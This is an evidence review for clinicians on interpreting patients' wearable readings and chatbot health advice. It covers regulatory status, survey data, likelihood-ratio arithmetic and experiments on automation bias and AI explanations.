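# How clinicians should weigh wearable readings and chatbot health advice that patients bring

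## What patients bring and the two errors to avoid

Consumer wearables are watches, rings, bands and over-the-counter sensors that people buy for themselves, mostly to track their heart rate, sleep and exercise. Health chatbots are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answer medical questions in ordinary conversation. Patients now bring wearable readings and chatbot advice to appointments, and the clinician has to decide how much this information should change the estimated likelihood of illness. That depends partly on who has tested the device or chatbot, and partly on how likely the illness was before the reading or advice was considered.

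A 30-year-old woman's watch notifies her overnight of an irregular pulse. This could be a sign of atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. But she feels well, has no history of heart trouble and exercises most days, and AF is rare at her age. If the alert is a false alarm and the clinician pursues it, she may go through weeks of monitoring, a cardiology referral and a good deal of worry over an illness she never had.

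The second case comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 short patient stories, each in 16 variants. One story describes a 36-year-old man with asthma who is wheezing and has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. Three physicians using clinical guidelines had judged that he should go to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 15 of 16 runs when given only his symptoms, and in 13 of 16 when also given his oxygen level, blood carbon dioxide and peak flow. Its explanations mentioned the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of trouble but discounted it, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. A patient who follows that advice, or a clinician who treats it as a second opinion,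 would miss an illness that needs emergency care.

Watches can also miss an episode of AF, and chatbots can recommend care that isn't needed. In the same experiment, the advice for a 24-year-old with a mild sore throat was mostly to see a doctor when the story gave only his symptoms, although the physicians would have kept him at home. Clinicians can make mistakes too. One who has seen twenty false alerts in young runners may dismiss the next alert, in a 70-year-old man who does have AF.

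Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that under-triage (advising less urgent care than the case needs) can delay or rule out life-saving treatment, while over-triage (advising more urgent care than the case needs) mainly increases the use of health services. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes an alleged case of under-triage. In the July 2026 lawsuit, the man alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. OpenAI says the chatbot does not replace medical professionals.

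### Five kinds of material

What patients bring falls into five kinds, and they have had very different amounts of checking.

1. A raw measurement, such as a heart rate, an oxygen saturation or an estimated blood pressure. Often only the maker has tested it. A regulator has reviewed it if the maker sells the function for medical use.
2. An alert from a cleared feature, meaning a function that a regulator has reviewed for a stated medical purpose. An irregular-rhythm alert that has passed such a review is the usual example.
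3. A composite score, such as "readiness" or "stress", which the maker computes from several signals by an unpublished formula. Outsiders can compare the score with other measures, but they cannot inspect how it came about.
4. Advice from a chatbot or other symptom checker, that is, software that takes a user's symptoms and suggests causes or how soon to seek care. Older symptom checkers ask fixed questions. The makers test these products, and independent researchers have tested some of them.
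5. A chatbot's reading of wearable data, in which the patient connects a watch to the chatbot and asks what the numbers mean. This is the newest kind, and the checking so far is largely the maker's.

One device can produce nearly all of these. Fierce Healthcare's *A look at wearable adoption trends and who's using 'smart' devices* describes Google's Fitbit Air, a $100 band without a screen that offers AF alerts, oxygen saturation, heart rate variability and sleep stages. Its users also get an AI health coach. The clinician therefore needs to know which function produced the number or message, because the brand of the device reveals very little about this.

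### Cleared and wellness functions

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. When the FDA clears a feature on a watch, its review covers only that feature's stated purpose. Wellness functions have had no such review. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document issued on January 6 to replace a 2019 version, covers products that makers intend only for general wellness and that pose a low risk to safety. The FDA does not intend to examine whether these products are legally medical devices, or to apply the device rules on premarket review and on reporting problems after sale.

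The law firm Cooley explains in *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) that the new version of FDA's general wellness policy expressly includes wearables that estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart rate variability (the small differences in timing between heartbeats). These wearables qualify only if the sensor does not pierce the skin and the maker does not offer the reading for diagnosis or treatment, present it as a substitute for a cleared device, or use it to prompt a specific medical action. Values that mimic clinical ones also need validation, though the maker's own testing can count. One of FDA's examples is a wrist-worn product that reports sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure, using an optical sensor for the last two. It qualifies as a wellness product if the blood pressure values have been validated.

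A patient can show a doctor a blood pressure of 150/95 from a wristband that no regulator has examined. The FDA warns that inclusion under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, gave MedTech Dive the example of a wearable that suggests sleep apnea, a condition in which breathing stops and starts during sleep. "Where's the clinical validation of this?" he asked. The doctor has to understand what the device measured and whether the measurement was accurate.

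The wellness policy excludes ordinary blood pressure monitors, glucose meters, devices that record and analyze an electrocardiogram (ECG, the electrical trace of the heartbeat), and any product that its maker intends for screening, diagnosis or alerts about a medical condition. It therefore does not cover alerts for atrial fibrillation (AF), which is a disease.

Clinicians could mistake a wellness product's notification for an alert from a cleared feature, because the two look much alike on a wrist. A wellness product may tell its user that an evaluation by a health professional could be helpful when a reading falls outside the range for wellness use. It is not allowed to name a disease, describe the reading as abnormal, cite a clinical threshold or provide continuing alerts to manage a condition. The resulting message is vague but still sends a worried person to the doctor, and clinicians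 should group it with the raw measurements. A clinician who sees a notification that names no condition has some reason to suspect a wellness function, and can look up the feature before giving it the weight of a reviewed one.

### Who has checked the chatbots

The main evidence of chatbots' quality comes from the companies that sell them. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that hundreds of physicians work with the company to write realistic health scenarios and detailed scoring guides, and that its newer models score higher on its test of difficult health tasks. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, an OpenAI executive puts the rate of correct referral to emergency care above 99% on such evaluations. Ramaswamy and colleagues got far worse results in an outside test of an earlier version. They suggest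 that consumer health AI may warrant safety evaluation before it reaches the market, as medical devices do. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment, but patients use it for both. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*, a Florida internist describes patients who cited chatbot conversations to justify stopping cholesterol medication.

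Chatbot interpretation of wearable data is newer still. On July 23, 2026, OpenAI began letting US users connect Apple Health and their medical records to ChatGPT, which can now use data from any app that shares with Apple Health. Physicians tested the feature before release, but the company warns that connected information may be incomplete or out of date, that a medication may stay on the list after the patient stops it, and that some proprietary scores may not transfer. The chatbot can also add its own errors to the sensor's, turning a weak oxygen estimate from a wellness sensor into a fluent paragraph that no longer shows how weak the estimate was. The original reading, with its date and the name of the function that produced it, is better evidence than the paragraph.

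### How many people use them, and why

KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, polled 1,343 US adults in late February and early March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. The figure was 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. In a later poll, published in June, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% two years before. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that the largest increases are among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over.

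By OpenAI's own count, more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, up from 230 million in January. The count includes people preparing for an appointment or planning a healthier routine, so it is a poor guide to how many are asking whether they are ill.

The most common reason people use AI for health information is speed. Among the AI users in KFF's March poll, 65% gave quick or immediate information as a major reason, 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 36% felt more comfortable looking in private. Some 28% had received test results before they could discuss them with anyone. Cost was a major reason for 19%, and the lack of a regular provider or an available appointment was one for 18% of all users and 38% of those under 30. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT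 take place outside normal clinic hours. Robert Shpiner, a physician at UCLA, argues in Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026) that people turn to the chatbot because it is available, whether or not it is wise, and that warnings about inaccuracy are correct but don't explain this demand.

Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports that nearly all people who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, and that some use it to make their own diagnoses. Satisfaction is poor evidence of accuracy, since a wrong but reassuring answer may satisfy a person for a while.

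Of those who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Many of the rest presumably had no need to. But because some people don't follow up, clinicians are more likely to see people a chatbot alarmed than people it wrongly reassured, and doctors who judge chatbots by the patients they see will tend to underestimate the problem of false reassurance.

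Wearables are at least as common. Rock Health's *What's your score?* reports that 46% of the 8,000 US adults it surveyed in December 2025 owned a wearable, up from 13% in 2015, although growth has slowed. Pew Research Center's *Just under half of adults under 50 have a smartwatch* (2026) reports that 37% of adults have a smartwatch, including 44% of those under 50 and 24% of those 65 and over. AF becomes more common with age, so smartwatch ownership is highest among the people least likely to have it.

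### The arithmetic of a test result

That mismatch matters because an alert's meaning depends on the person wearing the watch as well as on the watch. The pre-test probability is the chance, before considering the alert, that the patient has the illness. Sensitivity is the share of ill people the watch flags, and specificity is the share of well people it doesn't flag.

Suppose 1% of 1,000 people have some illness, and a watch detects it with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. These figures are invented. The watch flags nine of the 10 people who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are well.

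| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the illness, here 9 of 108, or about 8%. A watch that classifies 90% of people correctly is therefore wrong about eleven of every twelve people it flags. This happens because the illness is rare, not because the device is faulty. Well people outnumber ill people by 99 to 1, so the 10% of well people flagged by mistake far outnumber the 90% of ill people flagged correctly.

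Nobody wants to draw a table for every patient, and the likelihood ratio makes it unnecessary. It is the number by which a test result multiplies the odds of illness:

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability of illness divided by the probability of no illness. For a positive result, the likelihood ratio is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), here 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. For a negative result, it is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, here 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one-ninth. In the imaginary thousand, the pre-test odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 8%, as before.

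In an older patient with palpitations who wears the same watch, the pre-test probability is 20%. An alert raises the odds from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of about 69%. This patient is probably ill, while the previous patient is probably well despite an identical alert, so a clinician who treats every alert alike will regularly make one of the two errors.

A watch may repeat for months a test that a clinic would perform once, and 83% of owners wear theirs at least five days a week, according to TechTarget's account of the Rock Health survey. If a watch wrongly flagged 1% of well people each month, and the months were independent, about 11% would get at least one false alert within a year. Accuracy figures for wearables should therefore include the period they cover. Many wearable readings also have no known sensitivity or specificity for any illness. Clinicians then have no likelihood ratio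 to apply, so it is sensible to keep the pre-test estimate based on the history and examination.

The formula also applies to reassurance. Suppose a clinician thinks there is a 50% chance that the wheezing man needs emergency care, and a chatbot's advice to wait halves the odds. The odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2, which still leaves a 33% probability, far too high to send anyone home for two days. Even that reduction is doubtful, because the multiplication is valid only when a result adds information that the first estimate lacked. The chatbot's answer rests on symptoms the man typed in himself, and a clinician who has taken the same history has already included most of that information in the estimate.

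## What doctors do now with such readings and advice

Most doctors look at the wearable readings that patients bring, but very few have a set way of handling them. The main evidence is *AMA Multi-Country Study on Consumer Wearable Data in Clinical Practice*, by the American Medical Association (AMA, 2026) and Medscape, a medical news and education company. They surveyed 2,222 physicians online between January 15 and March 5, 2026, including 720 in the United States and about 300 each in Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. The questions covered only consumer wearables, not devices that a doctor prescribes.

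### Many look, few have a routine

Depending on the country, 85% to 90% of the physicians said they review at least one kind of wearable data "sometimes" or more often. The rest do so rarely or never, though only 3% of all the physicians said never. Heart data are among the most commonly reviewed, with 62% to 70% of physicians in each country looking at them at least sometimes. Composite scores are the least commonly reviewed, at 17% to 36%.

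The share of physicians who took a clinical action at least weekly because of wearable data ranged from 21% in the UK to 37% in Germany. The AMA's report does not break these actions down, so they could include ordering a heart monitor or just suggesting an earlier bedtime. No more than 6% of physicians in any country said they had built wearable data into their workflow, and in France only 1% did, so most of the action is improvised, often during a visit about something else. O'Reilly, in *Which specialties lead the way on using wearable data for care*, quotes an American neurologist who wants the data before the appointment because obtaining and interpreting them takes time in an already busy visit.

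Of the physicians, 21% said patients asked them at least weekly to review or discuss wearable data, and 16% said patients booked visits at least weekly because of such data. The AMA concludes that physicians typically act when patients ask them to. This conclusion rests on a correlation between requests and actions, which could arise because doctors who like gadgets may both attract more requests and act on more readings. If requests do prompt action, that is only partly reassuring, because a worried patient's request is not evidence that illness is more likely.

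Specialty makes a large difference.

| Specialty (respondents) | Review data at least sometimes | Act on data weekly | Have built data into workflow | See an advantage for patient care | Find interpretation very or extremely feasible in a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology (310) | 93% | 48% | 11% | 82% | 28% |
| Endocrinology (169) | 91% | 38% | 7% | 83% | 22% |
| Primary care (1,336) | 89% | 27% | 2% | 74% | 16% |
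| Pulmonology (180) | 84% | 27% | 3% | 64% | 16% |
| Neurology (227) | 69% | 19% | 2% | 71% | 16% |

The kind of data each specialty sees may be part of the explanation. Cardiologists most often review alerts and other events (82%), and some of those alerts come from cleared features whose findings can be checked with an accepted reference test. Pulmonologists most often review oxygen and breathing data (72%), which may come from an unreviewed wellness function. Primary care physicians see a mix of data and have little time to review it. They are also the doctors a patient with a new alert is most likely to reach first.

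The AMA attributes the differences between countries largely to payment, regulation and working arrangements. In Germany, for example, statutory health insurance pays for approved health apps, including some that use wearable data. But the mix of specialties also differed between the national samples, with cardiologists making up 27% of the German respondents and 7% of the Canadian ones. If the doctors in each country had acted at the average rate for their specialty, about 32% of the Germans and 29% of the Canadians would have acted weekly. The actual figures were 37% and 26%, so the mix of specialties accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap.

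The AMA gives no response rate, and doctors interested in wearables were probably more willing to answer. Of the respondents, 82% use a wearable themselves, compared with 46% of US adults in Rock Health's survey, although doctors' incomes could explain some of the difference. The true share of physicians who never look at wearable data may well be above 3%.

### What sets the regular users apart

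Only 85 of the 2,222 physicians said they already incorporated wearable data into their workflow. The AMA compared them with the others on five-point scales, and the largest differences concerned skill. The 85 rated the feasibility of discussing the data with patients at 4.0, against 2.8 for the others, and of interpreting it for decisions at 3.7, against 2.5. They also trusted the data's accuracy more (3.8 against 3.2).

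Regular users worried slightly less about false positives than the other group (2.7 against 3.0). This ranked eighth of the twelve factors the AMA compared. The groups also differed by 0.3 points in how much weight they gave to regulatory clearance, and the AMA calls them nearly identical on that factor. Regular users therefore still worry about false alarms. They differ mainly in feeling able to read the data and explain them.

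A single survey can't show whether this confidence leads doctors to use wearables or comes from using them. Specialty also complicates the comparison because, judging from the percentages in the table, more than half of the 85 doctors were cardiologists or endocrinologists, who made up only 22% of the sample. A cardiologist, who reads heart tracings routinely, will naturally find a watch's tracing easier to interpret than a family doctor will.

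In line with these results, the AMA advises physicians to give priority to cleared features and to algorithms with published validation, and to treat manufacturers' composite scores as low-confidence extra information until accuracy data exist. It says doctors should tell patients in advance that false positives and false negatives occur, and which alerts will lead to action. They should also press their practice for a workable way to review data during a visit, and record how the data influenced a decision, partly because of worries about liability.

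This advice is sensible, but it is a professional body's interpretation of an opinion survey, and no trial has tested whether doctors who follow it miss fewer illnesses or order fewer needless tests. Practice also falls short of it. Depending on the country, only 43% to 57% of physicians said that regulatory clearance is essential to their trust in a device's accuracy or strongly influences it.

### Diagnosing from a watch alone

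A small Welsh survey covers whether doctors check a reading before they act on it, which the AMA's figures don't. For *Wearables in Wales* (2024), Barrington, Yousef and Subbe sent a questionnaire to all 102 consultant cardiologists in Wales in November 2022 and received 25 replies. Twenty-three of the 25 used wearables often or sometimes to diagnose AF. Eleven (44%) had diagnosed AF from a patient's wearable alone. Ten of those eleven had then changed the patient's medication or prescribed anticoagulants without further tests. Anticoagulants prevent clots but raise the risk of bleeding.

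This may not be the over-reliance it appears to be. Barrington and colleagues point out that the European Society of Cardiology accepts a single-lead ECG of at least 30 seconds from a wearable as enough for a definite diagnosis. Such an ECG records the heart from one angle, whereas the standard hospital ECG uses twelve leads. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the British health service, did not support using consumer wearables to diagnose AF, and none of the 25 consultants knew of a local guideline. Cardiologists who read the tracing themselves would have been following the European guidance, but any who accepted the watch's automated result would have been trusting an algorithm with a decision about a risky drug. The published results don't separate the two groups.

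The sample is also tiny. With 25 replies, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. Enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply, and if none of the 77 who didn't reply had ever diagnosed AF this way, the share would be 11%. In an older international survey cited in the paper, 83% of 539 cardiologists, most of them heart-rhythm specialists, said they would diagnose AF from a wearable's single-lead tracing, and 73% of those would start anticoagulants without further investigation. So the Welsh figure isn't an outlier, though the international survey measured what specialists said they would do rather than what they had done.

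One of the Welsh cardiologists described the opposite error. A patient fainted because their heart had paused. A Holter monitor, a portable recorder that doctors prescribe for continuous monitoring, captured the pause, but the patient's wearable missed it. Anyone reassured by the wearable would have missed a serious cause of fainting.

Doctors outside cardiology seem more cautious about watch ECGs. In *Physician Attitudes on the Use of Smartwatch Cardiovascular Data in Patient Care*, Shroff, Draper and colleagues (2025) surveyed physicians in family medicine, internal medicine and cardiology at the University of Florida. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the median response was 4 to the statement that checking smartwatch data is valuable to patient care. The median was also 4 for trust in the accuracy of heart rate and step counts, but 3 for trust in the ECG. It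 was 3 for comfort with ordering tests or giving recommendations based on a watch ECG, and 2 for comfort with entering watch data in the medical record.

According to the paper, the doubt about the ECG is probably misplaced. It cites research that supports the accuracy of single-lead tracings, and other research that puts the error in watch heart rates at around 10% to 20% when the heart beats fast. If this is right, these doctors trust the less accurate measurement more. But only 79 of 256 physicians replied, 65% of them were residents (doctors still in specialist training), and 43% worked mainly with hospital inpatients. The results may not apply to an experienced family doctor who sees watch alerts every week.

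Doctors can misread a good tracing. *Primary Care Physicians' Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation* (Avidan, Weizman and colleagues, 2026) notes that guidelines require a physician with expertise in reading heart rhythms to confirm a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (AF), but don't define "expertise". According to the team's *Reply* (2026) to a letter about the study, the primary care physicians missed about 26 of every 100 tracings that showed AF (sensitivity 74.2%) and saw AF in 15 of every 100 that didn't (specificity 85.0%). Some caution about watch ECGs is reasonable for these doctors, even if the errors come from how they read the tracings rather than from the watch.

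### How often chatbot advice comes up

Doctors hear about only part of their patients' chatbot use. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,180 US physicians, about 30% believed that most of their patients probably use AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients disclose it, and 29% had never had a patient disclose it.

Companies that sell to medical practices report that patients bring AI-generated information much more often. Wolters Kluwer, which publishes clinical reference tools, reports in *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations with their doctors* that 60% of clinicians it surveyed say patients do this frequently or very frequently. The survey covered 355 doctors and nurses and 254 patients in March 2026, according to EMARKETER's *More patients are bringing genAI health advice to the doctor's office*. Tebra, which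 sells software to medical practices, surveyed 211 US providers in February. Of these, 38% said patients regularly bring ChatGPT summaries, and 37% said patients had made serious health decisions based on ChatGPT before consulting a provider, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT is showing up in patient appointments, healthcare providers report*.

The one large peer-reviewed survey gives a lower figure. Almalki and AlMubarak surveyed 393 physicians in Saudi Arabia in January and February for *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient* (2026). Two-thirds (262) had met a patient in the previous six months who used AI to look up health information, but only 56 (14%) said that patients present such information frequently or always. The researchers shared the survey on WhatsApp, Telegram, LinkedIn and X and asked physicians to pass the link on, so they couldn't calculate a response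 rate. Recruiting through social media also probably favored doctors who are comfortable with technology.

Much of the spread between 14% and 60% must come from differences in country, question wording and sample. "Regularly" and "frequently" have no fixed meaning, and a doctor who has just had a difficult conversation about ChatGPT may remember it as typical. The vendors also benefit from the impression that AI is changing every appointment. It is safer for clinicians to assume that chatbot advice will come up often enough to need a routine, and that many patients who have consulted a chatbot won't mention it.

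Pennic (2026), in *Zocdoc Report*, describes another vendor survey, commissioned by Zocdoc, a company that books medical appointments. The polling firm Censuswide surveyed 1,186 US adults and 1,000 healthcare providers in February 2026. Among patients, 23% said they had hidden their AI use from a doctor and another 24% said they would. Fear of judgment was the leading reason, at 39%. Of the providers, 72% said they can tell when a patient has used AI, but nobody appears to have tested whether they can.

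### Whether doctors engage, argue or ignore it

Most doctors say they discuss AI information that patients bring, but far fewer say it often influences their decisions. Among 262 Saudi physicians who had seen patients with such information, about 76% agreed that they discuss it and 5% disagreed. Fewer (55%) said they take it into account, and 16% said it frequently or always influences the consultation or diagnosis.

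A smaller Chinese survey had similar results. Researchers at Fudan University and Huashan Hospital questioned 75 doctors, nearly all from community health centers, for Shanghai Observer's *信医生，还是信AI* ("Trust the doctor, or trust AI", 2026). When AI advice conflicts with their own judgment, 48% discuss the advice further with the patient and 20% explain the difference in detail. Only two of the 75 reject the AI's answer outright. Their most common concern, shared by 81%, was that the advice isn't tailored to the patient. Advice that is correct in general can be wrong for a patient with a particular history or medication, and this takes longer to correct than a plain error.

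Patients report less engagement than clinicians do. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 87% of clinicians said they review the AI material and either explain how it compares with the evidence or use it in the discussion. Another 10% said they acknowledge it without reviewing it in detail, and 3% said they steer the conversation away from it. But 59% of patients said the clinician welcomed and engaged with what they brought, while 20% said the clinician listened without fully engaging and 19% said the clinician acknowledged the material but didn't discuss it. The two groups weren't describing the same visits, and "engaged" may mean different things to them. Still, clinicians have a reason to describe themselves as attentive, so patients' accounts deserve at least equal weight.

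Some patients say doctors rejected their chatbot information outright. In the interview study *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* (2026), a 55-year-old man with stomach cancer recalled that a doctor threw his printout down in front of him and said that ChatGPT should examine him. Other patients hid where their information came from because they feared ridicule or didn't want to seem disrespectful. But one patient's doctor responded well and mentioned using such tools too. Interviews like these show that dismissal happens and how it affects patients' openness, but they can't establish how common it is.

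Doctors and patients seem most likely to argue openly when the patient treats the chatbot as a second authority. Becker's Hospital Review quotes the Florida internist Jason Goldman on patients who respond to a recommendation by saying they will ask AI: "Then why are you here?" Korean psychiatrists describe both helpful and difficult encounters in *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* (2026). One was impressed by a patient who summarized conversations with an AI and asked for the doctor's opinion, which made good use of a short appointment. Others had patients who requested drugs because a chatbot had recommended them, or who checked the psychiatrist's advice against the chatbot's. Agreement between the two sometimes strengthened trust, and disagreement sometimes damaged it.

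Doctors' views of patients' AI use depend on the task. In the AMA's AI survey, 68% of doctors would sometimes or definitely want patients to ask AI about medications and side effects, while 49% would rarely or never want them to use it to interpret pathology results. Doctors were divided on patients asking about new symptoms before a visit, with 40% in favor and 35% against. ChatGPT Health was doing this task when it told the wheezing man to wait a day or two, so a doctor who welcomes this use still has to check the advice.

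Checking the information patients bring takes time. In the Saudi survey, 79% of the physicians who had met AI-informed patients said they spend longer with them, and 66% said the patients' use of AI makes decisions harder. In Zocdoc's vendor survey, 83% of providers said they have had to correct AI misinformation, and 63% said such visits take more time. TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026) describes a Physicians Foundation poll in which 95% of physicians were at least somewhat confident that they could identify and correct misinformation, but a third weren't confident they had enough time to do so. Only 3% called chatbots the biggest source of misinformation, while 48% named social media. A hurried doctor may acknowledge the printout and move on, leaving the patient feeling dismissed.

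### Over-reliance or dismissal

Neither over-reliance nor dismissal is well documented. For wearables, the evidence of over-reliance is more concrete, because the Welsh cardiologists reported treating patients based on a watch alone. But that evidence comes from only ten people in 2022, some of whom may have been following European guidance. For chatbots, dismissal is better documented, mainly because patients report it more often than doctors admit to it. Few doctors say that a chatbot's answer often influences them, but people are poor judges of what influences them. Experiments that show physicians AI advice and record their decisions test this better than questionnaires do.

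Self-reports also can't show whether the doctor's response was right. A physician may be right to ignore a readiness score, or may discuss a chatbot's advice at length and still send home a patient who needs the emergency department. To count the two errors, researchers would have to record the reading or advice, the doctor's decision and the result of a reference test for the same patients, including those the doctor reassured. The surveys contain no such records. Hutnyan (2026), in *Patient use of AI chatbots*, argues that researchers also still know "next to nothing" about what happens when patients use general chatbots in their own care.

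Doctors' reports also leave out patients who don't mention the readings or advice they acted on. Someone who has stopped a medication on a chatbot's advice, or put off a visit because a watch showed a normal heart rate, may not say so, and the doctor will usually find out only by asking.

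## Taking the history before reading the machine's verdict

Clinicians should ask early on whether a patient has consulted a watch or a chatbot, but they should read the result only after making an estimate of their own. The full order of work is:

1. Check for red flags, meaning symptoms or signs that call for urgent assessment whatever a device or chatbot says. Fainting is one, and so is wheezing that a rescue inhaler doesn't relieve. If there is a red flag, the urgent assessment goes ahead and everything else can wait.
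2. Take the history and examine the patient, asking about what happened rather than about the alert.
3. Write down a first estimate. A line is enough: the likeliest cause, any serious cause that is still possible, and roughly how probable each is.
4. Read the alert, the tracing or the chat.
5. Keep the estimate or change it, and write down which.

No trial has tested this sequence as a whole. One argument for it is that a clinician whose first estimate already reflects the alert will count the alert twice when applying its likelihood ratio. Suppose a patient's history justifies a 10% probability of AF, and the alert has a likelihood ratio of 9 (both figures are invented). The alert raises the probability to 50%. A clinician who sees the alert first may take the history with AF in mind and put the probability at 30%. Applying the same likelihood ratio then gives 79%, which is 29 points higher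 only because the clinician saw the alert first.

The other argument for taking the history first comes from experiments in which people saw an AI system's answer either before or after forming their own view. The results give it some support, but less than their publicity suggests.

### What a fluent explanation does

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI advice changes the diagnoses made by nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

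The 623 laypeople each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. An AI model also diagnosed each photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that the model would get 10 of the 12 right. Some participants saw only the model's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the photograph, a set of similar photographs, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model. The researchers gave GPT-4V the first model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain that diagnosis.

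| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Average accuracy across all the groups rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but only because the AI was usually right. For people who read written explanations, the gains and losses would cancel out if the AI were right about 61% of the time, assuming both effects stayed the same size. If the AI were right less often than that, they would be more accurate without it.

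The explanations were persuasive partly because they were plausible. In one case the model mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the error by pointing out that the two halves of the mole didn't match, which is a real warning sign for melanoma. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. A patient's certainty after reading a chatbot's explanation is therefore weak evidence that they are ill or well. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, points out that the doctor of a patient persuaded by a wrong explanation must both find the right diagnosis and talk the patient out of the wrong one.

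The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They looked at photographs of many skin diseases and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Without it, their first diagnosis was correct for only 11.5% of the photographs. AI advice raised that figure by about 21 percentage points, and wrong advice did no measurable harm. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe), lead author Orson Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a layperson uses the same explanation to form an opinion.

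That may be right, but doctors who are correct about one photograph in nine have little accuracy to lose. Their accuracy might be less steady on a task they normally do well.

### Whether the order matters

Xu and colleagues also randomly assigned participants either to give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's or to see the AI's answer from the start. They called a participant "deferential" if the participant misdiagnosed every photograph that the AI misdiagnosed. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first.

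Xu told Columbia DBMI that this order produced "particularly strong deference" among physicians. The statistics in the 2025 version of the paper are less decisive. The gap in deference between the two orders was 12 points after adjustment for differences between participants, and it could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.15). Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. The "deferential" label is also crude, because a doctor who ignored the AI but was right only 11.5% of the time would still count as deferential in roughly three out of four cases. Random assignment should spread this flaw evenly across the two orders, so it doesn't explain the gap, but it makes a real effect harder to detect.

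Other trials provide stronger evidence that incorrect AI advice can mislead doctors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes an experiment in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI and were free to ignore ChatGPT.

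This tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking is called automation bias. A 2026 randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce it. Seventy-two physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also received a nudge, which gave ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The researchers computed this rating by averaging scores from three language models.

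Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or very small. They received both parts of the nudge together, so the effects of each part can't be separated, and the trial didn't test whether doctors should form their own view first. It does suggest that doctors use advice better when they know how reliable it is. A patient's printout has no traffic light to show how reliable it is, but before reading the result, a clinician can look up whether the watch feature is cleared and how it performed in independent tests.

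### How far this applies to what patients bring

In all of these experiments, the AI was a tool for the person making the diagnosis, and none included a patient who arrived with its advice. The AI worked from the same photograph or written case that the doctor saw. A patient's chatbot has only the information the patient typed in or the data they connected, so it can be wrong for reasons that don't show in its answer.

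The social situation is different too. A doctor can close a window on a screen without offending anyone, but a patient may be hoping the doctor will agree with the chatbot, which could push some doctors toward accepting its advice. Others may trust a patient's printout much less than software their own hospital chose, and for them the greater danger is dismissing it. We therefore can't assume that the effects found in the experiments would be the same size in the consulting room or, for some doctors, even go in the same direction.

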